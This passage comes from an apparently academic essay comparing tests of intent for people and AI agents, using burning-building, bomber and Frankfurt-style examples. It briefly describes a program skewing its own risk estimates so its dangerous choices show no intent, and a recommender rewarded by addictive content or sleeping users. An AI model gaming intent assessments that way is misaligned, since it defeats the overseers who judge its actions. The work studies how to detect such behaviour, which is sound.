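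This works quite well for the tram driver, but a court still has to decide which alternative matters. The comparison has to include doing nothing, even if the agent had already decided to act, as the man in the job example had perhaps already decided to work and was only choosing where. Suppose a murderer has already decided to kill his uncle and is choosing between a gun and an equally lethal poison. If those were his only options, the uncle's death would be unavoidable, and choosing the poison would not show that he implicitly aimed at it. But he can still abandon his plan. In the burning building, doing nothing is also an option, but it gives the child no better chance.

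### Causing a death or leaving someone to die

Ashton's condition compares how likely the options are to *cause* the result, whereas *P*(*x* | *a*) is the chance that the result will *occur*. The two probabilities differ when an agent can leave someone to die.

Suppose that leaving the child inside the tall building does not cause its death. Then throwing the child has a 95% chance of causing the death, and leaving it inside has none. Since the parent has an option less likely to cause the death, throwing shows implicit aim. The exemption for unavoidable results would then fail in the case Ashton uses to explain it, so he needs omissions to count as causes, at least sometimes.

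Using the duty of care in his footnote to decide when they count would make a rescuer who owes the child nothing look more like a murderer than one who owes it care. Suppose leaving the child causes its death only when the person has a duty to care for it. A parent who throws the child from the tall building would then have no implicit aim, because leaving it would be equally likely to cause the death. A stranger who did the same thing for the same reason would have an implicit aim, because leaving the child would not cause the death. In the lower building, a stranger who throws the child to give it a 40% chance of survival would directly intend its death, and would avoid that intent by leaving it to burn.

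Counting every omission as a cause does not help. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) describes two assassins aiming at the same victim. If the first shoots, the victim collapses and the second bullet misses. If the first holds fire, the second bullet kills the victim, and under one well-known definition of causation, the first assassin's failure to shoot is a cause of the death. Beckers calls this absurd and uses a stricter definition that avoids it.

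Another of his examples shows a problem that can arise even with better definitions of causation. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on. If the second turns on his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode, but his switch causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves his switch off, the bomb has a 60% chance of exploding. Leaving it off would also help to cause any explosion, because the wiring includes a detonator that works only when the first switch is on and the second is off.

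| Second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

He turns it on. If the condition compares how likely the explosion is to occur under each option, he shows an implicit aim at it. If the condition follows Ashton's wording and compares how likely each option is to cause the explosion, he shows no such aim, but he would have shown one by leaving the switch alone. Beckers reports the same numbers under all three definitions of causation that he considers. He is writing about moral responsibility, but his conclusion that the chance of the outcome should come first is just as sensible for intent.

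Beckers illustrates a problem with using "occur" through a firing squad of ten. Each member is sure that the others will hit the prisoner, so holding fire would not make the death less likely, yet Beckers wants each of them to be responsible. He therefore also holds an agent responsible for choosing the option that is more likely to *cause* an outcome when two options make it equally likely to occur. In a test of intent, this tie-breaker would count against the parent at the window whenever throwing the child was more likely to qualify as causing its death than leaving it. It is better to omit the tie-breaker, since a soldier who aims carefully at a prisoner's heart gives plenty of other evidence of what he is trying to do.

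### Whose estimate counts

Ashton uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent can be wrong about whether a result is unavoidable. Suppose the parent in the tall building believes that fire has blocked the stairs, but they are clear and the child could walk down safely. By the parent's estimate, the child is equally likely to die whichever available action the parent takes, so throwing the child shows no implicit aim. This is the right answer, because an escape route the parent didn't know about can't show that the parent wanted the child to die. The parent may still have been careless not to check the stairs.

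An agent can also make the opposite mistake and show an implicit aim at a death that really was unavoidable. Suppose a nurse wants a poisoned patient to die and leaves an antidote in the cupboard, believing it would save him. The antidote has expired and would have done nothing. By her estimate, she could have made his death less likely, so she shows an implicit aim at it. Ashton already accepts that people can intend impossible results that they think are possible, and this case is similar. His claim that the condition stops agents from intending unavoidable results therefore holds, even for implicit aim, only for results that the agent *believes* to be unavoidable.

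Relying on the agent's own estimate also gives the agent a reason to estimate wrongly. Ashton worries that a program might learn a model of the world that suits its own objectives. If it predicted the same chance of injury for every route through a crowd, it could take the most dangerous one without showing an implicit aim. (This differs from removing its own options, because the safer routes would still be there.) Using a more accurate estimate would prevent this, but it would also attribute to the agent intentions it never had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a doctor who doesn't bother to read a warning and gives a patient a drug that kills him. They measure the doctor's blame using the probability he should have assigned to the death. This is reasonable for blame, because he should have read the warning, but it doesn't show that he intended to kill the patient.

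Some "model-free" learning programs have no such estimate. They learn from experience only how much reward tends to follow each action. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tries to fit these programs to the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent, which requires an agent to believe that its action might bring about the result. The paper suggests that training could count as a substitute for belief, because it makes the program more likely to repeat actions that led to the result, but acknowledges that this may be too loose a use of the word "belief".

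The less-likely-alternative condition requires more than Duff's definition does, because it needs the probability of the same result under each option. Expected reward does not provide those probabilities. Suppose a program values two actions at −10 points each. The first certainly loses 10 points by wasting fuel, while the second has a 10% chance of causing a death, which carries a 100-point penalty. The equal values don't reveal that the chances of a death are very different. An investigator could measure the risk by running both actions many times in a simulation and counting the deaths, but this would not show that the program had estimated it.

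### How much less likely

Even if the estimate is reliable, very small differences are still a problem, such as the one between the parent's 96% for the fall and 95% for the fumes. One remedy could be to require a minimum difference, so that implicit aim is present only if some alternative would have reduced the probability of the result by more than, say, five percentage points.

Requiring a minimum difference would excuse the parent, and it would let the self-driving car leave the garage, since its one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian is far below the margin. But it would also excuse two people who should not be excused: the insurance bomber, whose unreliable device increases the chance of an explosion by only 1.5 points, and an assassin who fires from so far away that he has a 1% chance of hitting his target. Ashton could say that both have an explicit aim, but that is little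 help where an aim is hard to establish. A minimum difference would also bring back the likelihood threshold that he rejects for direct intent.

A smaller margin of 1.2 points would work better for these numbers, because it would excuse the parent and the car but not the bomber. It would still excuse the bomber if the bomb had only a 1% chance of exploding. Comparing ratios is no better. A ratio test would excuse the parent's throw, because the two probabilities are almost equal in proportion. It would not excuse the assassin, whose chance of killing his target would be zero if he put the rifle down, making his action infinitely more dangerous than the alternative. But driving to the shops is also infinitely more dangerous than not driving, so the test would not excuse the car either. If the assassin stood far enough away, his chance of killing someone would equal the car's, and no test based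 on the size of the probabilities could separate them.

Small differences also add up. Suppose a program makes 100 decisions, each time choosing an action with a 1% chance of killing someone over one with no such chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, even though no single decision would exceed a five-point margin. Ashton similarly writes, in discussing recklessness in automated systems, that tiny risks can accumulate over many actions. He also notes that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone, so a single margin for every kind of harm would be hard to defend.

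A more promising test is how well a difference explains the choice. A frightened parent cannot tell 95% from 96%, so choosing the higher number is no evidence of intent. A program may be able to tell them apart reliably. If it repeatedly chose the option with the extra percentage point of risk when the options were otherwise equally good, that would be quite strong evidence that it was aiming at the death. If the riskier option was also faster each time, the evidence would be much weaker, because the program might only have been trying to save time.

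## Tests that fix the result or make it impossible

The less-likely-alternative condition compares probabilities and ignores what the agent wants. Some other definitions use the agent's preferences to work out what it would have done if its action had made no difference to the result. They seem to support Ashton's view that nobody can intend an unavoidable result, but whether they do depends on why the action makes no difference.

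### Two ways to make no difference

An action makes no difference to a result if the result will happen anyway, or if the action cannot produce it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention both possibilities in one example. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch. The bomb might have no effect on whether Rufus lives, because Rufus is about to die of a heart attack anyway or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. In either case, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb if he only wants Rufus dead.

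Under the guarantee test of intent, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the result been guaranteed under another action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Under the impossibility test, an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result. For example, Alice would not water plastic plants. Ashton proposed this test in 2022 for programs that do not assign values to situations in a form an investigator could read.

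The two tests are easily confused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition holds outcomes fixed rather than making them impossible. Ashton's 2021 preprint, however, describes intended outcomes under their approach as those that would change the agent's best plan if they were "not obtainable".

For most results this confusion is harmless, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an agent chooses action *a* over action *a′*, and the values it places on different results simply add up. Let *v* be the value of the result we are interested in, and let *c* be the advantage that *a* has over *a′* in every other respect, which is negative if *a* is otherwise worse. If only *a* produces the result, *a* is worth *v* + *c* more than *a′*. Guaranteeing the result under *a′* adds *v* to the value of *a′*, so the difference shrinks to *c*. Making the result impossible under *a* subtracts *v* from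 the value of *a*, and the difference is again *c*. By either test, the agent intends the result if *c* is negative, because *a* then has nothing else to recommend it. (If *c* is exactly zero, the guarantee test still gives intent, while the impossibility test depends on how the agent breaks ties.)

The two tests agree about both the payment and the deaths in the insurance bomber example from Ashton's companion paper. The bomber values the payment at 100 points and shopping at one. If there were no payment, planting the bomb would only make him miss shopping and kill people he has nothing against, so *c* is negative and he intends to collect the money. If the bomb killed no one, planting it would still be worth 99 points more than shopping, so he does not directly intend to kill.

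The two tests can disagree when the result is certain under both actions. The agent then gets *v* whatever it does, so it can only have chosen *a* for its other advantages, *c*. Guaranteeing the result under *a′* leaves the difference in value between the actions at *c*, because the result was already certain. The agent still chooses *a*, so by the guarantee test it does not intend the result, however much it wants it. Making the result impossible under *a* alone reduces the difference to *c* − *v*. If *v* is greater than *c*, the agent will switch to *a′*, so by the impossibility test it does intend the result.

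### Two parents at the window

Suppose the child in the tall building is now certain to die whether the parent throws it out of the window or leaves it inside. One parent loves the child and another hates it, and both throw it out.

The loving parent values the death at −100 points and the child's choking on the fumes at a further −20. Throwing is therefore worth −100 and leaving is worth −120. The hateful parent values the death at 50 points but cannot stand the sound of coughing, which he values at −5. For him, throwing is worth 50 and leaving is worth 45. Both parents value an unharmed child at zero. The table gives the value of each option as things are and under three changes.

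| Situation | Loving: throw | Loving: leave | Hateful: throw | Hateful: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | −100 | −120 | 50 | 45 |
| Death guaranteed if the child stays inside | −100 | −120 | 50 | 45 |
| Fall cannot kill the child | 0 | −120 | 0 | 45 |
| Neither fall nor fumes can kill the child | 0 | −20 | 0 | −5 |

The guarantee test compares the first two rows, which are identical. Both parents still prefer to throw, so by this test neither intends the death. The impossibility test compares the first row with the third. If there were a net below the window, the loving parent would throw the child with relief, but the hateful parent would leave it inside, where it would still die.

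| Test | Does the loving parent intend the death? | Does the hateful parent intend the death? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit aim | No | No |
| Guarantee test | No | No |
| Explicit aim | No | Yes |
| Impossibility test | No | Yes |

Implicit aim and the guarantee test give the same answers because each requires an option that doesn't exist. Implicit aim requires one that makes death less likely, and the guarantee test requires one under which a guarantee of death would change something.

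The guarantee test correctly explains why each parent threw the child rather than waiting. If the child were certain to die inside without choking, both parents would find leaving it as good as throwing it. So both intended to avoid the choking, one for the child's sake and the other for his own. But the test cannot show whether the death was also one of the hateful parent's reasons for throwing, because it never changes whether the child dies. Since he faces the same choice as before, his failure to change his mind is weak evidence that he did not intend the death.

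### The guarantee test in full

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner developed the guarantee test to cope with uncertainty and with agents who have several reasons for acting. A *setting* is everything outside the agent's control that affects what happens, such as whether a fuse works. The expected utility of action *a*, written EU(*a*), is the value of the action in each setting *s*, weighted by the probability that the agent gives to that setting:

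EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Now suppose the agent does *a′* instead, but we hold some set of outcomes *O* at the values they would have had under *a*. If *O*(*a*, *s*) stands for those values in setting *s*, the expected utility of *a′* becomes

EU(*a′*; *O* as under *a*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a′*, *s*, *O*(*a*, *s*))

The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to a set *O* that meets two conditions:

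1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*; *O* as under *a*) for at least one action *a′* in the reference set.
2. No smaller set of outcomes taken from *O* meets condition 1.

*O* is a smallest set of outcomes that would leave the agent with no reason to prefer *a* if another action also produced them. The reference set never includes *a*.

The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons, like the man who took a job both for the pay and to impress his girlfriend. Suppose Louis values Rufus's and Sibella's deaths at 50 points each, and leave aside his risk of going to prison. If only one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so a test that guaranteed one death at a time would imply that he intended neither, which is absurd. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would remove his reason to plant the bomb contains both deaths, so under the definition he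 intends both.

Condition 2 keeps side effects out of the package. Suppose Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and doesn't care about Sibella. Guaranteeing both deaths would again remove his reason for planting the bomb, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone. The package with both deaths is not the smallest, so he does not intend to kill Sibella.

The exact wording of this condition matters. When Ashton restates it in his companion paper, he considers only smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. To test whether Louis intended Sibella's death, we would then have to keep her death in every set. Her death alone would not remove his reason for planting the bomb, but her death and Rufus's together would, so Louis would count as intending to kill her. Even the loving parent would count as intending the child's death, because the death and the absence of choking together make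 leaving as good as throwing, while the death alone does not. The original condition avoids this because it also covers the set that contains only the absence of choking.

The original condition also rules out intending a result that is certain when that result is the only outcome in the package. If the result is the same under *a* and *a′* in every setting, holding it fixed does not change the value of *a′*. Condition 1 then requires that EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*) for some alternative. But the empty set is smaller than any package, so condition 2 requires it to fail condition 1, which means that EU(*a*) > EU(*a′*) for every alternative. These two requirements contradict each other. If the agent preferred *a* from the start, guaranteeing the result cannot remove that preference, and if it was indifferent, there is no preference to explain.

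Intending to affect an outcome is weaker than intending to bring it about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because it is the only way to treat a malignant cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. They therefore add that an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it intends to affect which outcome occurs, thinks this one possible, and expects no other possible outcome to be better. For the doctor, that outcome is the patient's survival.

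### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues object that this last step lets an agent intend outcomes that it does not believe it can influence. Their example is a program that recommends videos and earns a point when the user watches. Some users like comedy and others like drama, and the program can detect each user's taste. Users watch any video that matches their taste, but they also watch any addictive video. The program can therefore score equally well by recommending videos that match a user's taste or addictive ones.

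Now suppose that a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an especially high reward. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep, but a sleeping user is the best possible outcome for it. According to Ward and colleagues, the 2018 definition therefore implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. This is backwards, because the program was trying to keep people watching while they were awake.

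Their remedy is to ask in which settings the agent intended the outcome. They guarantee the outcome only in some settings and look for the smallest set of settings where this guarantee would make another policy (a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes) just as good. Suppose the user is awake 90% of the time and asleep 10%, and that watching is worth one point in either case. Showing addictive content earns one point every time. A perverse policy of showing comedy to drama lovers and drama to comedy lovers earns a point only when they are asleep, or 0.1 points on average. If we guarantee that users watch whenever they are awake, the perverse policy also earns one point on average. Guaranteeing it while they sleep adds nothing, because the app keeps running anyway. So the program intends people to watch while awake, but not while asleep.

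The objection does not show that the 2018 definition allows an agent to intend a result that is certain in every setting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first require the agent to intend to affect the matter at all, and the parents in the simple model of the burning building fail that requirement. The recommender passes because it can usually influence whether people watch. But the definition then picks out the best outcome without requiring that the agent can influence it in the setting where it occurs.

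Ward and colleagues go further and conclude that if an outcome in a given setting is the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it there, whatever its policy. They derive this from a theorem that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They argue that a decision does not cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever the agent decided. This is close to Ashton's claim that nobody can intend an unavoidable result, and it covers the agent's intent in general, not just what its choice reveals.

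But requiring a result to be the same under every policy in this setting is stricter than requiring it to be equally likely under every policy. Suppose the fall and the fumes each have an 80% chance of killing the child, independently of each other. The death is unavoidable under Ashton's condition, because neither option makes it less likely. Yet there is a 16% chance that the fall would kill the child and the fumes would not, and in that setting the child dies only if thrown.

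Under Ward and colleagues' test, the hateful parent can intend the death in that setting. Throwing is worth 40 points to him on average (80% of 50), and leaving is worth 35 after the coughing. If the death inside the building were guaranteed only in the setting where the fall alone would be fatal, leaving would gain 8 points (16% of 50) and be worth 43. That is more than 40, so he intentionally causes the death if that setting is the actual one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test holds the death fixed in every setting at once. Leaving is then still worth 35, because the settings where only the fall would kill and those where only the fumes would kill cancel out, so he does not intend to affect the death.

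Ward and colleagues' answer is not obviously better here. The parent knew that throwing the child would not make death more likely, and he chose it to avoid hearing the coughing. The guarantee makes leaving more attractive partly because it adds deaths in settings where the child would have survived the fumes, but does not prevent deaths in other settings where throwing would have saved the child. This compensates him for listening to the coughing, but it does not follow that the extra deaths were his reason for throwing the child.

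### A child saved from the fumes

So far, death has been certain under both options, with its cause left unspecified. A more detailed model gives a surprising answer about the hateful parent.

Suppose the model includes whether the child breathes the fumes. A child who is thrown breathes none and dies from the fall, while a child left inside dies from breathing them. The parents' values are unchanged, and death is still certain either way. But if we guarantee that the child breathes no fumes, a child left inside survives, because nothing else in the model would kill it.

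| What we guarantee if the child stays inside | Loving: leave | Hateful: leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −120 | 45 |
| Death | −120 | 45 |
| No fumes | 0 | 0 |
| Death and no fumes | −100 | 50 |

Throwing is still worth −100 to the loving parent and 50 to the hateful one. For the loving parent, a guarantee of no fumes is more than enough to make leaving as good as throwing. The smallest package therefore contains only the absence of fumes, so the loving parent does not intend the death. For the hateful parent, the same guarantee makes leaving much worse, because the child would live. If only the death is guaranteed, he still has to listen to the coughing. Leaving reaches 50 only when both are guaranteed, so the smallest package includes the death, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he intends to bring it about.

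The same calculation works under Ward and colleagues' definition. The hateful parent intentionally causes the death, although the death occurs under every policy, so their general result does not hold for this model. In their proof, they assume that guaranteeing an outcome adds nothing if the outcome is the same under the chosen policy and the alternative. This is true when we guarantee only that outcome. But if we also guarantee the absence of fumes, we remove the backup that made the death certain, and guaranteeing the death then makes a difference.

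This answer is welcome because it separates the two parents in the way that explicit aim does. But it depends on the coincidence that the fumes the hateful parent wants to avoid would also have killed the child. Suppose instead that he doesn't mind the coughing, and throws the child because his arms are tired from holding it. Resting them is worth 5 points to him. If we guarantee him that rest, leaving the child to die in the fumes is worth 55, as much as throwing it. The smallest package then contains only the rest, so by this test he no longer intends the death. He wants the child dead exactly as much as before, so it is hard to see why his reason for minding the wait should settle whether he intended to kill.

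The guarantee test therefore supports Ashton's claim about unavoidable results only in models that leave out the backup cause, which would otherwise have produced the result. In models that include it, whether the test counts the result as intended depends on what else the agent wanted.

### What exactly becomes impossible

The impossibility test also needs careful wording. In Ashton's 2022 version, we imagine that *the chosen action* cannot cause the result. For the hateful parent, this means that a fall cannot kill the child but the fumes still can. If we imagined instead that nothing could kill the child, throwing would be worth 0 to him and leaving −5 because of the coughing, as in the last row of the first table of parents' values. He would still throw the child, and we would wrongly conclude that he did not intend the death.

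An older test has this difficulty. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a choice as an influence diagram, a chart with arrows from decisions to events and from events to the agent's gains and losses. The test again looks for the smallest set of events whose deletion changes the agent's best plan. In the trolley problem, saving five people gains the agent 5 points and killing the man on the side track loses 1. The agent still pulls the lever if we delete the man's death and the lost point, so the death is a side effect. If we delete what happens to the five, the agent has no reason to pull the lever, so saving them is intended.

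It is unclear whether deleting an event amounts to guaranteeing it or making it impossible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later described the 2015 test as fixing events, which would make it a guarantee test. In his companion paper, Ashton found the wording "a little ambiguous" and changed it so that an event cannot turn out as the agent foresaw, whatever the agent does. His version is an impossibility test, but it removes the result from every option at once.

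The choice between these readings makes no difference to the insurance bomber, because going shopping was never going to kill anyone. It makes no difference to the hateful parent in the simple model either, though the answer there is less satisfying. Throwing keeps its 5-point advantage whether we guarantee the death, delete it or block it under both options, because each change affects throwing and leaving equally. We find out that he would not throw a child who was going to survive the fall only if we block the death under throwing but keep it possible under leaving.

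The impossibility test also depends on what else changes when the result becomes impossible. Suppose the bomb could not kill the passengers because they all had parachutes. The plane would still explode, the insurer would still pay, and the bomber would still plant the bomb. If the bomb were a dud instead, the insurer would not pay and he would not plant it. The test would then imply that he intends the deaths, although he only wanted the money. The parachutes are the better comparison because they prevent the deaths without changing the explosion. A causal model can enforce this by changing one event without changing the events that led to it, as Ashton does in the companion paper. In his 2022 wording, he refers only to another world in which the result is not possible by performing the action, and does not specify which of these worlds to imagine.

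Even with the right comparison, an agent can want a result and still act the same way without it. Suppose the coughing would cost the hateful parent 60 points instead of 5. Throwing the child is still worth 50, while leaving it is now worth −10. With a net below the window, throwing would be worth 0, and he would still throw the child to escape the noise. By the impossibility test, he does not intend the child's death, even though he wants it as much as before. It would be odd if a stronger dislike of coughing could remove his intention to kill.

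A test that makes one death impossible at a time also fails when Louis wants both of his victims dead. If Rufus wore a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if she wore the vest, he would still plant it to kill Rufus, so by this test he intends neither death. Making both deaths impossible together solves this, just as guaranteeing both did, but Ashton's 2022 test considers only one result at a time. If an agent changes its action when the result becomes impossible, and nothing else important has changed, that is good evidence that it intended the result. But an agent that carries on may still have intended the result, because it may have had another sufficient reason to act.

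Ashton's 2022 article also mentions a question from the philosopher Anthony Kenny that does not depend on what the agent would have chosen instead. If the result had not occurred, would the agent merely have been sorry, or would it have failed in what it was trying to do? The parent who resents the child but throws it from the lower building to save its life may be a little sorry if it survives, but has succeeded. The hateful parent who throws the child to be rid of it has failed if it lands in a net, however much he also disliked the coughing. Kenny's question gives the right answer for both, but to use it we must already know what the parent was trying to do. The counterfactual tests were supposed to help us find that out, and Ward and colleagues accordingly use a version based on behaviour alone to look for intent in language models.

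## Wanting what would have happened anyway

Kenny's question assumes that the hateful parent can be trying to bring about a death he has no power to prevent. Taken literally, Ashton's remark about unavoidable results implies that the parent can't. Philosophers have discussed people in this position for centuries, but mostly to ask whether they act freely or deserve blame.

### A locked room and a hidden backup

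John Locke gave an early example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he has been longing to see, and locks them in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays to talk, never finding out that he could not have left. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to going, but is not free, because he could not go if he wanted to.

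While the man believes that the door is open, it is natural to say that he intends to stay. This fits Ashton's condition, since by his own estimate he could have made staying less likely by walking out. If someone then tells him about the lock, he will be just as glad to be there, but he will have nothing left to decide, except perhaps whether to bang on the door. The lock will keep him in the room whatever he does. He is then like Ashton's football spectator, who wants a result but does nothing to produce it. So far this supports Ashton, because a man who wants a result does not seem to intend it once he knows that it is unavoidable.

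This is harder to say of someone who produces the result. The best-known examples come from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are not morally responsible for an action they could not have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable".

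Frankfurt begins with a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something when he receives a threat. Unless he does that very thing, he will suffer a penalty that no reasonable person would accept. Jones might be so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him, or so frightened that he forgets his decision and obeys. Frankfurt is more interested in a Jones who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but who acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

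One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain to make him decide for it. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Philosophers now call this a Frankfurt case. The agent could not have done otherwise, yet it seems unreasonable to excuse him.

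Frankfurt explains why by imagining the case without Black. Jones would still have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's presence doesn't help explain what he did, and Frankfurt thinks there is no reason to give it any weight in judging him. He suggests that when we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we assume this is why the person acted. In his revised principle, a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

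*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, but rejects Frankfurt's defense of that view. The paper argues that people who start from the common-sense principle have no good reason to give it up when they hear about Jones and Black. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer accepts that Frankfurt may have separated responsibility from control, but denies that this shows responsibility to be compatible with determinism.

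Frankfurt's argument is easier to accept when applied to intent. Jones's intention depends on his own beliefs and reasons, which Black never changes. If Jones would have intended the result with nobody else around, it is hard to see how Black could remove that intention by being present and doing nothing.

This is not yet an objection to Ashton, because the case doesn't require Jones to know about Black. If he doesn't know, then by his own estimate he could have made the result less likely by deciding against it, so he meets Ashton's condition. To test the condition, we need a Jones who knows Black is there, is certain Black would succeed, and still acts for his own reasons.

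### A Jones who knows about Black

Frankfurt does not say what Jones does. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. If Jones had not poisoned the drink, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness starts from how much Jones raised the probability of Smith's death by poisoning the drink. Suppose Black has a 70% chance of succeeding, and ignore any difference in cost to Jones. Smith is certain to die if Jones uses the poison and has a 70% chance of dying if Jones doesn't, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0.3. If Black is certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for Smith's death is zero, "although he intends to kill him". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because real backups are never certain. They compare it to voting for a candidate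 whom the army would install anyway, where we could never be quite sure that the army would succeed.

They do not work out the intent in the same detail, remarking only that it seems reasonable to assume that Jones's preferences are such that he intended the poisoning and its outcome. To see what those preferences have to be, let Smith's death be worth 10 points to Jones, and subtract 1 point if he poisons someone and 3 if he shoots someone. Poisoning the drink is then worth 9. If he refrains, Black makes him shoot Smith, which is worth 7. Under the guarantee test, we look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make refraining at least as good as poisoning.

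| What we guarantee if Jones refrains | What happens | Value to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Jones shoots Smith | 7 |
| Smith's death | Jones shoots Smith | 7 |
| No shooting | Smith lives | 0 |
| Smith's death and no shooting | Smith dies and Jones does nothing | 10 |

Only the last row reaches 9. Neither guarantee is enough without the other, so the smallest set contains the death. Jones therefore intends the death, even though he is certain it would have happened anyway. One guarantee disables the backup, which lets the other make a difference, as with the fumes in the burning building.

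The test also gives a sensible result for a reluctant Jones, who values Smith's death at −10. He poisons the drink (−11) because he would otherwise have to use the gun (−13). If he were guaranteed not to have to shoot, he would refrain, since Smith would then live. He therefore intends to avoid the shooting but does not intend the death.

The murderous Jones is also a counterexample to Ward and colleagues' general result about outcomes that are the same under every policy, and his case shows where their proof goes wrong. Jones fits their theorem that anyone who intentionally causes an outcome is an actual cause of it, but the general result does not follow. Their appendix adapts Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which allows some other facts to be kept as they were when the decision is changed. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's illustration, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy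 would have thrown his own rock if she had not. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown *and Billy had still held back*. Jones is likewise a cause of Smith's death, because Smith would have lived if Jones had not used the poison and nobody had fired the gun. The proof does not count Jones as a cause because it changes his decision without keeping anything else fixed.

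The numbers are still somewhat unsatisfactory, because the test's result depends on Jones's dislike of guns. Suppose shooting someone would lose him 1 point, the same as poisoning. Refraining is then worth 9 even if we guarantee nothing, so he has no preference for the poison. Under the test, he intends an outcome only if guaranteeing it would remove that preference. The test therefore implies that he intends nothing, although he has just poisoned a man he wants dead.

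If Black planned to do the shooting himself, with no trouble to Jones, refraining would be worth 10. If Jones cared only about Smith's death and avoiding trouble for himself, he would then put the bottle away and wait. Under these tests' assumptions about choice, an agent always needs a further reason to act when the result is certain anyway, such as the satisfaction of performing the act. A test based on why the agent preferred one option will identify that reason, and may or may not identify the result as well.

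But people do not reconsider all their options before every movement. Suppose that at eight o'clock Jones, who has never heard of Black, is stirring poison into Smith's drink. A minute later he gets a message from Black explaining Black's whole plan, and he believes it completely. He puts his phone away and carries the drink through. Jones intended Smith's death at eight on any account of intention. It would be very strange if the message ended that intention while he went on with the same plan for the same reason. One could reply that the message gave Jones a chance to stop, so carrying on shows that he wanted something more than Smith's death. That would be true of some people, but Jones may not have reconsidered. Frankfurt's threatened man also acts on a decision he made before he learned that he had no acceptable alternative.

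### Is there anything left to settle?

The best case for Ashton's principle comes from the account in *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman, 1997), which describes intentions as attitudes for settling questions that are up to the agent. An intention settles a question in fact by causing one outcome rather than another, and in the agent's mind by representing the question as decided. On this view, you cannot intend something that is not up to you, because you have no decision to make about it. So once Jones knows about Black, he cannot intend Smith's death, just as Locke's man cannot decide to stay in a room he knows is locked.

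Velleman illustrates the idea with someone who says from his armchair, "I'm going out for a walk". This could be a mere prediction, but it could also express an intention, if saying it helps to get him out of the chair because he would rather go than have spoken falsely. He then represents the walk as something that will happen because of what he has just said, not something that was going to happen anyway. Before he speaks, there is not yet a correct answer for him about whether he will go, whereas for a Jones who knows about Black, there is already a correct answer about whether Smith will die.

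Gilbert Harman holds that someone who intends to do something believes that he will do it because of that intention. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler go further and argue that an intention is itself a belief. On their account, to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it on the basis of one's practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do).

These views explain why foreseeing something differs from intending it. If Smith's wife discovers Black's plan, she may be certain that her husband will die tonight. She does not intend his death, because her certainty comes from evidence about Black, not from a decision of her own. The philosopher Michael Bratman has pointed out that believing something to be inevitable does not commit anyone to intending it. But it doesn't follow that the belief prevents anyone from intending it. Jones can be certain of Smith's death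 both because he knows about Black and because he has decided to use the poison, and the first reason need not rule out the second.

The logicians John Horty and Nuel Belnap put a requirement like Velleman's into a formal definition of agency, the "deliberative stit", where "stit" is short for "sees to it that". At any moment several futures are open, and each available choice keeps some of them open and closes the rest. An agent deliberatively sees to it that *x* if its choice meets two conditions:

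1. *x* holds in every future that the choice keeps open.
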